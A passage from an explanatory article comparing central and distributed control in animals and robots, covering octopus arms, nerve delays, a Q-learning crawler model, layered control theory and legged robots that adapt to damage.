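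These results are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that an octopus has nine brains, one in its head and one in each arm. If the arms were independent brains, each would have to learn the maze for itself. Gutnick prefers to speak of "one brain and eight very clever arms". Each arm does a lot of its own processing, but it also takes part in layered control. In the texture maze, the arm explores the tube and senses its surface, while the brain probably links the texture to food and makes what was learned available to the other arms. *Lessons for Robotics* concludes from the mazes only that the brain has some information about the direction in which an arm extends, which is much less than a complete picture of the arm's shape.

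### Memory in cells and tissues

Some biologists attribute learning even to living things that have no neurons. Michael Levin of Tufts University says in an IAI TV interview (*Michael Levin*) that his group has found memory and a capacity for learning in cells and tissues. He regards it as an assumption that only brains have these abilities. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, treats cognition as a matter of degree and defines it as a capacity to sense, process and act on information. The paper also describes the opposing view that cognition requires particular structures or abilities, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols. Supporters of that view warn that a looser definition would apply to anything that responds to its surroundings.

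There is decent evidence for some simple forms of learning in single-celled organisms. *Stentor*, which is trumpet-shaped, curls up when an experimenter jolts its dish, but does so less often as the jolts continue, which looks like habituation. The Transmitter also describes a 2021 experiment on three species of amoeba that normally move towards one electrode in an electric field. Researchers put food at the other electrode, and the amoebae later moved that way even without food. Cheng thinks this is probably the best evidence of learning in single cells, because the amoebae moved against their natural tendency. Botton-Amiot and colleagues regard the question of whether single cells learn as unsettled.

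Problem solving is harder to assess. The slime mould *Physarum* has no neurons, but it can find a short route between two pieces of food in a maze. Its body is a network of tubes, and those that carry more fluid grow stronger. If two equally wide tubes connect the same points and one is twice as long, the shorter one carries two-thirds of the flow, so it grows at the expense of the other. Solé and colleagues say that the route emerges from the way the mould's growth interacts with the walls of the maze, rather than from computation inside the mould. Whether this counts as problem solving depends on how the term is defined, even if everyone agrees on how the mould finds the route.

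Alison Hanson, who studies hydra, argues that human intelligence can't have appeared suddenly, because evolution reuses the same building blocks. That is a good reason to study simple organisms, but they may not have every ability built from those blocks. Wings, for example, evolved from older parts that many flightless animals also have.

Experiments can settle some of the disagreement. If a tissue without neurons changed its response after paired stimuli but not after the same stimuli unpaired, that would show that association does not require neurons. Researchers could then test for extinction, or test whether one part of the tissue can use what another part has learned, as octopus arms seem to. Solé and colleagues also propose a practical test of whether the tools of behavioural science give researchers an advantage in studying cells. Describing a tissue as having a memory would be worthwhile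 if it led to successful predictions that a purely chemical account had missed.

The remaining disagreement is about definitions, and it could persist even if everyone agreed on how an amoeba behaves. Mariam Aly, who studies human memory, defines learning as a change in how the nervous system works as a result of experience. An amoeba has no nervous system, so by that definition it can't learn. Cheng counts acquiring and using information about the world as cognition, which makes every living cell cognitive, because even a microbe compares the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment ago.

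## What mathematical models say about when a centre helps

In a mathematical model, researchers can give the same body one controller or many and compare the results, which nobody can do with a living octopus. They can also work out how much worse a controller performs when it is far from the muscles or receives only local information. The answers depend heavily on their assumptions about the body and its signals.

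### The time a signal takes

The most common argument against a distant controller is delay. An elephant's leg is about 3 metres long, and the fastest nerve signals that More, Hutchinson and colleagues (2010), in *Scaling of sensorimotor control in terrestrial mammals*, measured in an elephant travelled at 70 metres per second. A signal from the foot to the top of the leg and back therefore takes

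2 × 3 m ÷ 70 m/s ≈ 0.086 seconds

or 86 milliseconds. A shrew's leg is 3 cm long and its nerves carry signals at 42 metres per second, so the same trip takes 1.4 milliseconds. The elephant's leg is 100 times as long as the shrew's, but its nerves are less than twice as fast.

Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit into a nerve. More and colleagues calculated that an elephant would need a million times as many fibres as a shrew, each 100 times as thick, to match the shrew's delay and its precision in sensing and moving. It would need that many because its legs have a million times the volume. The main nerve of its leg would be 30 metres across, compared with 0.3 mm in a shrew.

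Travel along the nerves is only part of the delay. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, added the time it takes to sense a stretch, cross the synapses, activate the muscle and build up force. For a mammal of mass *M* kilograms, they estimated the total as

delay ≈ 31 × *M*^0.21 milliseconds

This gives a delay of about 10 milliseconds for a 5-gram shrew and 180 for a 5-tonne elephant. Large animals also take slower steps, which makes up for most of the difference. When an animal is about to break from a trot into a gallop, the delay is about 25% of the time each foot spends on the ground for a shrew and 60% for an elephant. In a sprinting animal of about 200 kg, such as a large deer, the delay lasts nearly as long as the foot is on the ground, so if the animal steps in a hole, it has to recover with its other legs.

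These figures are for the stretch reflex, which goes only as far as the spinal cord and crosses a single synapse there. A response that involves the brain takes longer. Putting the controller right beside the muscle would save only about 1 of the shrew's 10 milliseconds and about 70 of the elephant's 180, because most of the remaining delay is the time the muscle takes to develop force. The limb then has to start moving, and *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* found that this takes disproportionately longer in large animals too.

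An octopus has more to gain from local control because its nerve signals are so slow that a round trip along one arm takes about as long as an elephant's entire reflex. Shortening the distance that signals travel would help a robot much less, because electrical signals cross its wiring almost instantly and its delays come mainly from sensors, computation and motors.

Animals can also compensate for delay by predicting what their bodies will be doing when a command arrives. More and Donelan describe evidence that the human nervous system does this with an internal model of the body. Because such a model has to combine information from many body parts, long delays can be a reason to have a centre as well as to avoid one.

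### A crawler made of suckers and springs

*Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) compares central and distributed control in a simulated crawler loosely based on an octopus. Its body is a row of suckers with a spring between each pair of neighbours. A wave of contraction runs from tail to head. The crawler can't control this wave, only whether each sucker sticks to the ground or slides. If the suckers stick at random, the body stretches and shrinks but on average goes nowhere.

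The wave changes each spring's rest length, the length at which it neither pushes nor pulls. In a crawler with 12 suckers, the rest length of spring *n* at time *t* is

*l*ₙ = 1 + 0.25 sin(*t* − 2π*n*/12)

so it varies between 0.75 and 1.25, and each spring reaches its maximum slightly later than the one behind it. Let *s*ₙ be how far the spring ahead of sucker *n* is stretched beyond its rest length, and *s*ₙ₋₁ the same for the spring behind. A sliding sucker with a spring on each side moves at a velocity of

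*v*ₙ = 10(*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁)

while a sucker that sticks has a velocity of zero. For example, if the spring ahead is compressed by 0.02 and the spring behind is stretched by 0.03, both push the sucker backwards, and its velocity is 10 × (−0.02 − 0.03) = −0.5. It would do better to stick.

The crawler can sense only whether each spring is stretched or compressed, not by how much. It has no information about where its suckers are or what stage the wave has reached.

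### Learning by trial and error

In Heydari and colleagues' sea star model, each foot followed a fixed rule. Gagliardi and Seminara's crawler instead learned when to stick, using Q-learning. The learner keeps a table with a row for each state it can sense and a column for each action it can take. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its current estimate of the reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses well from then on.

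At each step the learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random in case it turns out better. It then receives a reward *R*, finds itself in a new state *s*′, and corrects the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The term max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the largest entry in the row for the new state. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ (0.99 here) makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The crawler's reward is the forward speed of its centre of mass, or −1 if it moves backwards.

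Suppose an entry is 0.50, the reward is 0.02 and the best entry for the next state is 0.60. The new estimate is 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.614, which is 0.114 higher than the old one. If α is 0.1, the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.5114. Over many thousands of steps, actions that tend to lead to forward movement get higher entries than the alternatives.

In the fully distributed crawler, each sucker is a separate learner that senses only the springs next to it. In the centralised versions, one or more control centres each sense all the springs within a group of suckers and control every sucker in it. A group of *n* suckers has *n* − 1 springs between them, so its centre can sense 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns of stretching and choose among 2ⁿ patterns of sticking.

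| Learner in a 12-sucker crawler | States | Actions | Entries in its table |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inner sucker | 2² = 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One of two centres, with 6 suckers each | 2⁵ = 32 | 2⁶ = 64 | 2,048 |
| A single centre, with all 12 suckers | 2¹¹ = 2,048 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 8,388,608 |

The head and tail suckers touch only one spring, so they need four entries each. The distributed crawler therefore has 88 entries, the crawler with two centres has 4,096, and the crawler with a single centre has about 8.4 million. Each extra sucker makes a single centre's table four times as large. A computer can easily store 8.4 million numbers, but the learner can learn about each entry only by trying that action in that state.

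Gagliardi and Seminara trained the distributed crawler in two ways. In one, each sucker learned its own rule. In the other, which they call "hive" learning, all the suckers read and updated the same table and so had to follow one shared rule.

### How much a centre helped the crawler

A 12-sucker crawler with a single centre moved about 17% faster than one whose suckers learned independently, and about 30% faster than one whose suckers shared a rule. Two or more centres did almost as well as one, were much easier to train, and worked in longer crawlers where training a single centre failed. With 15 suckers, a single centre's table has more than 500 million entries, and the single centre performed slightly worse than three centres.

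Under the shared rule, an inner sucker sticks when the spring ahead is compressed and the spring behind is stretched, so that both force it backwards. The rule works in a crawler of any length without retraining. Independent suckers did better, but they were hard to train, and Gagliardi and Seminara couldn't get them to learn in crawlers with more than 15 suckers. Each sucker's reward depended on all the others, which were changing their behaviour at the same time, so a good choice could easily go unrewarded.

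The centre seems to help by making up for poor sensing. A single sucker can't detect what stage the wave has reached, but a centre that senses all 11 springs can work it out from the pattern. The wave of compression travelled the whole length of the body under central control but stopped near the middle when suckers followed the shared rule. A rule that Gagliardi and Seminara wrote by hand, using the exact timing of the wave, performed better than the rules the distributed suckers learned, though the independent learners came close. Better sensors or a shared clock might therefore provide part of the same benefit without a centre.

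Even the distributed crawler relies on some central help. The wave that moves its body is the same for every sucker and comes from outside the learners. During training, every sucker also receives a reward based on the speed of the whole body, which no sucker could measure by itself. The experiment therefore compares ways of deciding when suckers stick, in a body whose muscles are already coordinated.

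### What happened when suckers failed

Distributed control was less robust to damage than central control in this model, contrary to what one might expect. Gagliardi and Seminara took the best policy for each type of control and made a randomly chosen sucker fail at each step, so that it stuck or slid at random. This reduced speed by less than 10% under central control and by about 20% under distributed control. If normal speed is 100 under distributed control and 117 under central control, the failures would reduce these to about 80 and at least 105, so central control's advantage would grow from 17% to more than 30%.

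The head sucker mattered most, and when it failed permanently, the fully distributed crawler lost about 60% of its speed, while the crawler with two centres lost less than 20%. Under distributed control, each sucker responds only to the springs beside it, whereas a centre responds to the whole pattern of springs in its group. This may be why one faulty sucker disrupts a centre less. The crawlers could not relearn after the failure, so the test shows how well their existing rules worked with a faulty sucker but not how quickly they could adapt.

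Gagliardi and Seminara showed that central control can protect against faulty parts, but they did not test the failure of a centre itself, which is the usual worry about centralised control. If a single centre failed and all its suckers stuck at random, the crawler would stop, since random sticking produces no net movement. If one of two centres failed, half the suckers would still follow a useful rule.

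The model also has no signal delay. The wave takes a twelfth of a cycle to pass from one sucker to the next, so a centre that received its information that late would respond as if the wave were one sucker further back. It could probably learn to correct for this, because the wave is regular. It could not correct for a sudden slip on uneven ground in the same way, but the simulated ground was flat, so the model did not test this.

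The learners all used tables, which treat each pattern of springs as unrelated to the others. A neural network can apply what it learns from one pattern to similar ones, so it might make a single centre much easier to train. The crawler's behaviour suggests the improvement could be large, since only 26 of the 2,048 possible spring patterns occurred under the best single-centre policy. The rapid growth of the tables is therefore a good argument against centralised Q-learning with tables, but a weaker one against centralised control in general.

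### Measuring how closely the parts are linked

The springs make each sucker's best action depend on what is happening elsewhere in the crawler. Other bodies may be linked less closely, and the centralisation measure of Neveln and colleagues is one way to test this. It takes the information a control signal shares with the whole body and subtracts the information the signal shares with its own part. Some of the information may be the same in both amounts, and the subtraction cancels it. For example, suppose a muscle's signal shares 0.5 bits with the average movement of all the legs and 0.3 bits with the movement of its own leg, and 0.2 bits are common to both. The signal then has 0.3 bits that are only about the whole body and 0.1 bits that are only about its own leg. The difference is 0.2 bits, the same as 0.5 − 0.3.

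Neveln and colleagues checked the measure on a mathematical model of a six-legged animal, where they knew how centralised the control was. Each leg was an oscillator that cycled about ten times a second, and they could vary how strongly the legs pulled one another into step. They disturbed one leg by varying amounts and used the size of the disturbance as the control signal. When the legs were independent, the measure was negative. As they strengthened the coupling, it rose above zero and then levelled off, as a measure of centralisation should.

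The result can depend on what the researchers count as the signal. In the running cockroaches, the value was positive only when Neveln and colleagues included the exact timing of the electrical spikes in the muscle. When they used only the number of spikes, the signal carried slightly more information about the muscle's own leg.

Neveln and colleagues also tested Minitaur, a four-legged robot whose front and back legs affect each other through the movement of its body. They moved weights along the robot to change how easily it tipped. Its centralisation was negative in every arrangement, and for the back legs it was lowest in the arrangement where they expected the mechanical coupling to be weakest. The robot was therefore less centralised than the cockroach by this measure, although they caution that comparisons between such different systems can only be rough.

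They suggest that designers should emphasise sensing of the whole body where a positive value is beneficial, and local sensing where a negative value is. Designers can't tell from the measure which is beneficial, because it describes how a body moves under its present controller. A robot might have a low value because its controller makes poor use of information about the other legs.

### Fast reflexes and slow plans

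The crawler model leaves out delay, which is central to *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from the limit that More and colleagues described, in which a nerve of a given size can have a few thick, fast fibres or many thin, slow ones. A nerve with many fibres carries more information, so the choice is between speed and accuracy.

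Nakahira and colleagues consider a mountain biker trying to stay on a trail. At each time step, a bump or a bend pushes the rider off course by up to one unit. If a correction arrives *T* steps after the push and the nerve carries *R* bits per step, no controller can guarantee a worst-case error smaller than

max(0, *T*) + 1/(2^*R* − 1)

The first term is the error from delay, and the second is the error from imprecision. If the rider sees a bend in advance, *T* falls by the warning time, and the first term disappears once *T* reaches zero.

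Suppose a rider has a fast nerve that carries one bit per step with a one-step delay, and a slow nerve that carries four bits per step with a four-step delay. The rider can't see bumps coming but sees bends five steps ahead.

- For bumps, the fast nerve has an error of 1 + 1/(2 − 1) = 2, and the slow nerve has an error of 4 + 1/(16 − 1) = 4.07.
- For bends, neither nerve is late. The fast nerve has an error of 1, and the slow nerve has an error of 0.07.

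If separate layers deal with bumps and bends, the total error is the sum of the two layers' errors. This total is 3 with two fast nerves, 4.13 with two slow nerves, and 2.07 with a fast nerve for bumps and a slow one for bends. In this model, layered control is useful because the body can foresee some problems but not others.

Human eye movements fit this pattern. When the head moves, a reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the view steady. The reflex responds in about 10 milliseconds, using signals from the inner ear that travel through a nerve with about 20,000 fairly thick fibres. Following a moving object takes about 100 milliseconds and relies on the optic nerve, which has about a million thinner fibres. A hand moved from side to side in front of the eyes therefore starts to blur at one or two cycles per second, but if the hand stays still and the head shakes instead, the hand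 looks sharp up to a much higher frequency.

Nakahira and colleagues also tested the idea on four people who steered along a winding trail on a computer screen while a motor jolted the wheel. The error from bumps and bends together was close to the sum of the errors from each alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the assumption that the two layers work separately, but not very strongly, because the correlation between the combined error and the sum was 0.57, so the sum accounts for only about a third of the variation. Nakahira and colleagues acknowledge that on a real trail, bumps could also shake the rider's view and interfere with planning.

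The model explains why a body might have a fast layer and a slow layer, but not why the fast layer should be in a limb. The reflex that steadies the eyes runs through the brainstem and the reflexes for bumps run through the spinal cord, both of which are part of the central nervous system. A robot's wires also don't impose the trade-off between speed and accuracy that nerves do. The same trade-off may still arise in computation, because a careful plan usually takes longer to compute than a simple response. Nakahira and colleagues point out that a machine with heavy computation can use a slower planner if it also has a reflex.

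### How far to share measurements

Local controllers can also share information without sending it all to a centre. Juncal Arbelaiz, a mathematician who works on control, studies how far that information needs to travel. According to the World Economic Forum's *How jellyfish could inspire the next generation of soft robotics*, octopuses and jellyfish inspired the work, and controlling soft robots is one of its aims. A soft robot might have sensors and actuators all along its body, and its designer would need to know how much performance it would lose if each actuator used only the nearest sensors.

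In *Optimal estimation in spatially distributed systems*, Arbelaiz, Bamieh and colleagues (2024) answer part of this question for a body with a sensor at every point. They use the Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a system's state by combining a prediction with noisy measurements. The filter can use every measurement, but in a broad class of systems the best weight for a measurement falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the point being estimated, so distant sensors hardly matter.

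How quickly the weight falls depends on the body and its sensors. If disturbances spread through the body by diffusion, as heat spreads along a metal bar, the distance over which measurements are useful follows

distance ∝ √(*a* σᵥ / σ_w)

where *a* is how readily a disturbance spreads, σᵥ is the amount of noise in the sensors and σ_w is the size of the unpredictable disturbances. If the sensors become four times as noisy, the useful distance doubles, because averaging over more neighbours helps to cancel the noise. If the disturbances are four times as large, the distance halves. The prediction is then less reliable, and the sensor at the spot itself is the best guide to what has just happened there. Good local sensors therefore reduce the need for sharing, which fits the crawler, where the centre helped to make up for crude ones.

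In one special case, sharing measurements doesn't help at all. This typically happens when neighbouring sensors make similar errors, which averaging cancels less well, and the distance over which the errors are similar matches the distance over which the body's dynamics link its parts. The filter at each point then needs only the measurement made there. Neighbouring points may still have to exchange estimates, because what happens next at one point depends on what is happening beside it.

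These results assume an endless line of identical parts that respond in proportion to whatever acts on them. Real limbs have ends, and in the crawler the sucker at the head end mattered most. The results also cover only how to estimate what the body is doing, not how to decide what to do about it, which is also part of control.

McCurdy, Collins and Jensen (2026), in *Conditions for Complete Decentralization of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the second half. They ask when the best possible controller, free to use all the information, would use only local information anyway. One of their examples is a fish tank with bass that eat shrimp. Let *x*₁ be how many bass there are above the desired number and *x*₂ the same for shrimp. One controller adds or removes bass at a rate *u*₁, and another does the same for shrimp at a rate *u*₂. In a simple version,

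d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*₁

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*₂

so extra shrimp increase the number of bass, and extra bass reduce the number of shrimp. If errors and effort count equally for both species, the best controllers are *u*₁ = −2.41*x*₁ and *u*₂ = −2.41*x*₂. Each needs to count only its own species, even though the two affect each other. If one controller adds too many bass, they eat more shrimp, and the shortage of shrimp then reduces the number of bass. The interaction corrects the mistake without any exchange of information.

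If the two species helped each other instead, the −*x*₁ in the second equation would become +*x*₁. The best rule for the first species would then be *u*₁ = −2.62*x*₁ − 1.62*x*₂, and the rule for the second would be the same with *x*₁ and *x*₂ swapped. Each controller would need information about both species, because an excess of one increases the other and the errors build up. The need for shared information therefore depends on the kind of interaction as well as its strength.

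Purely local control is optimal only when the interaction and the costs are in exactly the right proportions. A small departure from these proportions makes sharing information useful again, though probably only slightly. McCurdy and colleagues also varied the interaction and the costs, and found that the settings requiring no sharing performed neither best nor worst. A designer who can choose the body as well as the controller might therefore find a combination that needs little communication and still works well.

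McCurdy and colleagues found the opposite in a ring in which each part drifts towards the state of its neighbours, as in diffusion. If performance is scored separately for each part, the best controller always needs shared information. The crawler's springs link neighbouring suckers similarly, which fits the finding that pooling information made it faster. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the crawler, because its suckers can only stick or slide, while the controllers in the theorem can push with any force.

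## Robots built with control in their limbs, suckers and valves

A working robot with distributed control shows that such control is feasible in a real body, which a mathematical model can't do. To show that it is better than centralised control, researchers would have to run a centralised controller on the same body, and robot builders have rarely done this.

### Behaviours that override one another

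In the early 1980s, roboticists usually divided a mobile robot's program into a chain of steps from sensing through planning to movement, and every step had to work before the robot could do anything. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided the program by behaviour instead. The lowest layer of its subsumption architecture kept the robot from touching things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. The robot could move as soon as the lowest layer worked, and Brooks could add the others without changing that layer.

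Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along fixed connections. A higher layer can block a lower module's outgoing messages (inhibition) or replace its incoming messages with new ones (suppression). Both effects wear off after a set time.

Suppose the wandering layer is sending the robot north-east when the sonar detects a box to the north. We can write each influence on the robot as a pair of numbers, the first for east and the second for north. The heading is (1, 1). The program treats the box as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance, and here it might be (0, −0.8). Two modules now disagree:

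- Runaway, in the lowest layer, uses only the force from the box and sends a command to flee south.
- Avoid, in the wandering layer, adds the force to the heading, gets (1, 0.2) and sends a command to go almost due east.

Both commands go to the module that turns the robot. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's, so the robot goes round the box instead of fleeing. If the box were half as far away, the force would be four times as strong, the sum would be (1, −2.2), and Avoid would also steer mostly south. If the wandering layer broke down and stopped sending headings, Avoid would send nothing, the suppression would wear off, and Runaway would steer the robot again.

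Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, and two people could herd it through doorways. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped until another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal.

Brooks did not run a conventional planner on the same robot. His design was also distributed only in the sense that its modules divided the work by behaviour, as the clusters in the fly connectome seem to, and not by body part. The modules all steered the same wheels, and most of the processing ran on a separate computer linked to the robot by radio.

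Subsumption robots were much faster than robots that stopped to plan, but they struggled with longer tasks. The most ambitious was Herbert, which was meant to find drink cans in an office and bring them back. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), there is no record of Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly, and no later subsumption robot matched its abilities.

Part of the problem was that Brooks and his followers kept stored information to a minimum, because a robot's record of the world can go out of date. A robot fetching a can may face the same table on its way out and on its way back, and its sensors alone may not show whether it should be going to get the can or returning. A smooth wall can also deflect sonar and seem to vanish, and a robot that remembered the wall would be less likely to drive into it.

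The way higher layers overrode lower ones also caused problems. Gat quotes a critique by Hartley, who found that it interfered with the lower layers' internal workings, so a small change to a lower layer could require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that a lower layer sometimes needed to override a higher one.

Two robots built soon afterwards, Tooth and Rocky III, kept the layers but had the higher ones give instructions to the lower ones instead of replacing their output. They collected small objects and ran dozens of trials without failing, although their task was easier than Herbert's, and their programmers had to rewrite the program to change their task. Around 1990, three groups separately developed a three-layer design. A fast controller links sensors to motors and stores almost nothing, a sequencer remembers what has happened and chooses which behaviour to run,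 and a slow planner makes predictions. Gat's account of this history is not neutral, because he designed one of these systems, but the three-layer design did become the usual one.

### Rules that pass from leg to leg

Brooks's robot had wheels, so it didn't have to coordinate limbs. Holk Cruse and colleagues studied how stick insects do this and built what they learned into Walknet, an artificial neural network that has controlled several six-legged robots. Each leg has its own controller, which switches between stance, when the foot is on the ground and pushing the body forward, and swing, when the foot is in the air and moving to its next foothold. According to *Adaptive Control Strategies for Interlimb Coordination in Legged Robots*, these controllers contain no central pattern generator, and six rules based on sensory signals coordinate the legs. The four that do most to set the timing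 and placing of steps are:

1. While a leg is in swing, it stops the leg in front from lifting.
2. When a leg lands, it prompts the leg in front to lift.
3. As a leg in stance moves further back, it increasingly prompts the leg behind to lift.
4. A swinging leg aims for a spot just behind the foot in front.

The other two rules share out the load and deal with one foot treading on another.

When the middle leg on one side lifts, rule 1 keeps the front leg on the ground, so the body doesn't lose two neighbouring supports at once. Once the middle leg lands, rule 2 prompts the front leg to lift. Steps therefore travel along the body from back to front, although no controller contains that order. When the robot walks faster, each stance gets shorter but a swing takes about as long as before, so more legs are in the air at the same time. *Decentralized control of insect walking* reports that *neuroWalknet*,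 a 2020 version, produces patterns with three, four or five feet on the ground, as well as stable patterns in between.

Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues (2013), in *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking*, report that Walknet can coordinate up to 18 leg joints on uneven ground, walk round curves and cope with the loss of a leg. Schilling and Cruse (2023), in *neuroWalknet, a controller for hexapod walking allowing for context dependent behavior*, later studied reflexes within a single leg, which can change depending on what the insect is doing. The main test in this work is how closely the network reproduces stick insects' behaviour. The results are therefore good evidence about how insects might walk, but they don't show that a centralised controller would make the same robots walk worse.

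Walknet relies partly on mechanical coupling. *A hexapod walker using a heterarchical architecture for action selection* describes this coupling as important but not sufficient, so the legs also exchange signals. Another group set out to find how much a robot could do without these signals.

### Legs that respond to the weight they carry

Owaki and Ishiguro (2017), in *A Quadruped Robot Exhibiting Spontaneous Gait Transitions*, used a 2 kg robot with one motor in each leg and a pressure sensor in each foot. Each leg has an oscillator whose phase, φ, goes from 0° to 360° during one step. The leg swings forward during the first half and is in stance during the second. For leg *i*, the phase changes at a rate of

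dφᵢ/d*t* = ω − σ*N*ᵢ cos φᵢ

where ω is the leg's natural speed, *N*ᵢ is the force on its foot, and σ is how strongly that force affects the oscillator. No leg receives a signal about any other.

With the robot walking slowly, ω was 6 radians per second and σ was 6. Suppose a foot carries a steady 2 newtons while it is on the ground, so σ*N* is 12. One step then goes as follows:

- In the air, the foot carries nothing and the phase advances at 6.
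- When the foot lands at 180°, the cosine is −1 and the rate jumps to 6 + 12 = 18. The leg hurries into its stance.
- In mid-stance, at 270°, the cosine is zero and the rate is back to 6.
- At 300°, the cosine is 0.5 and the rate is 6 − 6 = 0. The leg stops and goes on supporting the body.
- When another leg lands and takes some of the weight, the force falls. Once it is below 1 newton, the phase can advance all the way to 360°, and the leg lifts.

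The force on one foot depends on what the other feet are doing, so it acts as a signal between them. For example, if the left hind leg is holding the body up, it stays on the ground until the left front leg has landed and the body has moved forward.

The researchers changed the robot's gait by changing only ω. At ω = 6 it walked, with the feet landing in the order right hind, right front, left hind, left front. At 9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together, and at 26 it galloped. For about a second before galloping it cantered, as horses do. The equation helps to explain these changes, because a leg can get stuck in stance only if σ*N* is greater than ω. At walking speed this takes just 1 newton, about 5% of the robot's weight, so a leg stays in stance until it carries almost nothing. At galloping speed it takes 4.3 newtons, about 22%, so legs rarely get stuck.

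The trot and the gallop were also the most energy-efficient gaits at the speeds where they appeared. The change between them was not entirely smooth. At some intermediate values of ω, the robot could settle into either of two gaits, depending on how it started, and the researchers raised ω abruptly to get past an unstable range.

Owaki and Ishiguro argue that their approach needs less computation than a centralised one, but they did not try a centralised controller on this robot. One microcontroller calculated all four oscillators, so only the information each leg used was distributed, not the calculation. A single command to all the legs set the speed, as may happen in animals, where the midbrain sends a signal related to speed.

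Several other designs produce similar gaits, so the gaits alone are weak evidence for this particular rule. *A simple rule for quadrupedal gait generation determined by leg loading feedback* (Fukuoka, Habu and Fukui, 2015) describes a simulation in which built-in connections between the legs made them trot by default, and feedback from the load turned the trot into walks, canters and gallops. *Brainless Walking* (Masuda, Naniwa and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-legged robot with no sensors or microprocessor, in which one motor per leg was connected straight to a power supply. The legs fell into a steady gait by themselves, and raising the voltage changed it. An electric motor at a fixed voltage turns more slowly under load, so it responds to weight somewhat as Owaki and Ishiguro's oscillators do.

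The approach also works with six legs. In all ten trials in *A Minimal Model Describing Hexapedal Interlimb Coordination*, doubling the speed parameter changed the gait from four feet on the ground to three.

Ishiguro's group has since applied the same equation to turning. A galloping animal that turns left normally lands its right front foot first and then its left. In *A simple robot suggests trunk rotation is essential*, Maeta, Hattori and colleagues (2025) tested whether posture could produce this order. They built a robot with two front legs, wheels in place of hind legs, and a trunk that could tilt sideways or bend. When they tilted the trunk 10° to the left, the robot turned left, and within four strides its right front leg was landing first, as in animals. Bending the trunk by 10° without tilting it also made the robot turn, but the legs kept alternating evenly.

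Tilting the trunk changed the weight on each leg, and the load rule adjusted the legs' timing in response, so the robot turned without any turning command to the legs. This is useful for layered control because a higher controller could command only the trunk and leave the timing of the legs to the load rule. But the experimenters chose the angles, and they did not compare the load rule with a controller that planned the footfalls.

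### Carrying on after losing a limb

Supporters of distributed control often expect it to cope well with damage. In *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017) first shortened or removed arms from ten live brittle stars and found that the remaining arms quickly took on new roles. Animals left with a single shortened arm still moved at more than half the speed of those with five shortened arms. When the researchers fixed a brittle star on a stand so that its arms couldn't touch the ground, the arms lost their coordination, but regained it as soon as the animal was back on the floor. This suggests that the arms coordinate largely through their contact with the ground.

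The team then built a robot with five arms and two motors in each. Every arm follows the same local rule:

- It makes small random movements until it feels a force from the ground.
- If the force helps the body in the intended direction, the arm pushes harder.
- Once the arm has swung far enough, it lifts and moves back for another stroke.
- If the force would hold the body back, the arm doesn't push.

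The researchers broke off the ends of the arms while the robot was walking. Within a few seconds it was moving steadily again, with the same rules and settings. It slowed markedly only when it had just one arm left, or two that weren't next to each other.

An operator chose the robot's direction with a joystick, and each arm used that direction to determine whether a force was helpful. Control was therefore layered, with a person as the top layer. *Flexible Coordination of Flexible Limbs* extended the design to long, bendy arms but still relied on a central command for direction, and in its simulations the researchers had to adjust a setting for different bodies. They also found that a real brittle star's arm responded to touch without any of the central disc, but could crawl only if a piece of the disc was still attached. *Decentralized Control Mechanism for Determination of Moving Direction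 in Brittle Stars*, also from 2019, addresses how the arms could settle on a direction without a centre.

Kano and colleagues compared their brittle star robot's recovery time with published times for other robots, which ranged from several tens of seconds to several minutes, but they did not test a centralised controller on their own robot. The other robots had different bodies, and many were learning a new way to move after the damage. The brittle star robot didn't need to learn, because its rule already worked for any number of arms. If a central computer ran the same rule for all five arms, the robot could recover just as fast. The result is therefore a good argument for simple rules that don't depend on an intact body, but a weaker argument for putting those rules in the arms.

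*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes legs that are complete robots, each with its own battery, motor, sensors and processor. A single leg can roll, turn and jump. Up to five can be bolted together to form larger robots that run over grass, sand and tree roots. When the researchers cut modules off a four-legged version, the rest kept moving, even after kinds of damage not included in training.

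The hardware is highly distributed, but the control is central. When modules join, a single policy takes readings from the whole body and commands every motor. It runs on a separate computer that communicates with the robot by Wi-Fi, although Yu and colleagues say that most of the policies are small enough to run on one module. To prepare for damage, they trained a version of the policy to imitate a set of expert policies, each suited to a different injury. The undamaged robot moved as fast with this version as with the original. So a centralised controller can cope with lost limbs if its training includes such losses and the remaining parts still have power. The team didn't give each leg its own policy, so the results don't show which kind of control copes better.

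Another option is a network that changes the strength of its connections as the robot walks, as in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025). That robot moved at about 5 cm per second with one damaged leg and about 4 cm per second with both front legs damaged, which left it without sensing or control in half its legs.

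### An arm whose suckers grip by themselves

Distributed control suits soft robots especially well because their shape is hard to track. In 2026, the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) described an octopus-inspired arm in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The silicone arm is 41 cm long and has ten suckers that get smaller towards the tip.

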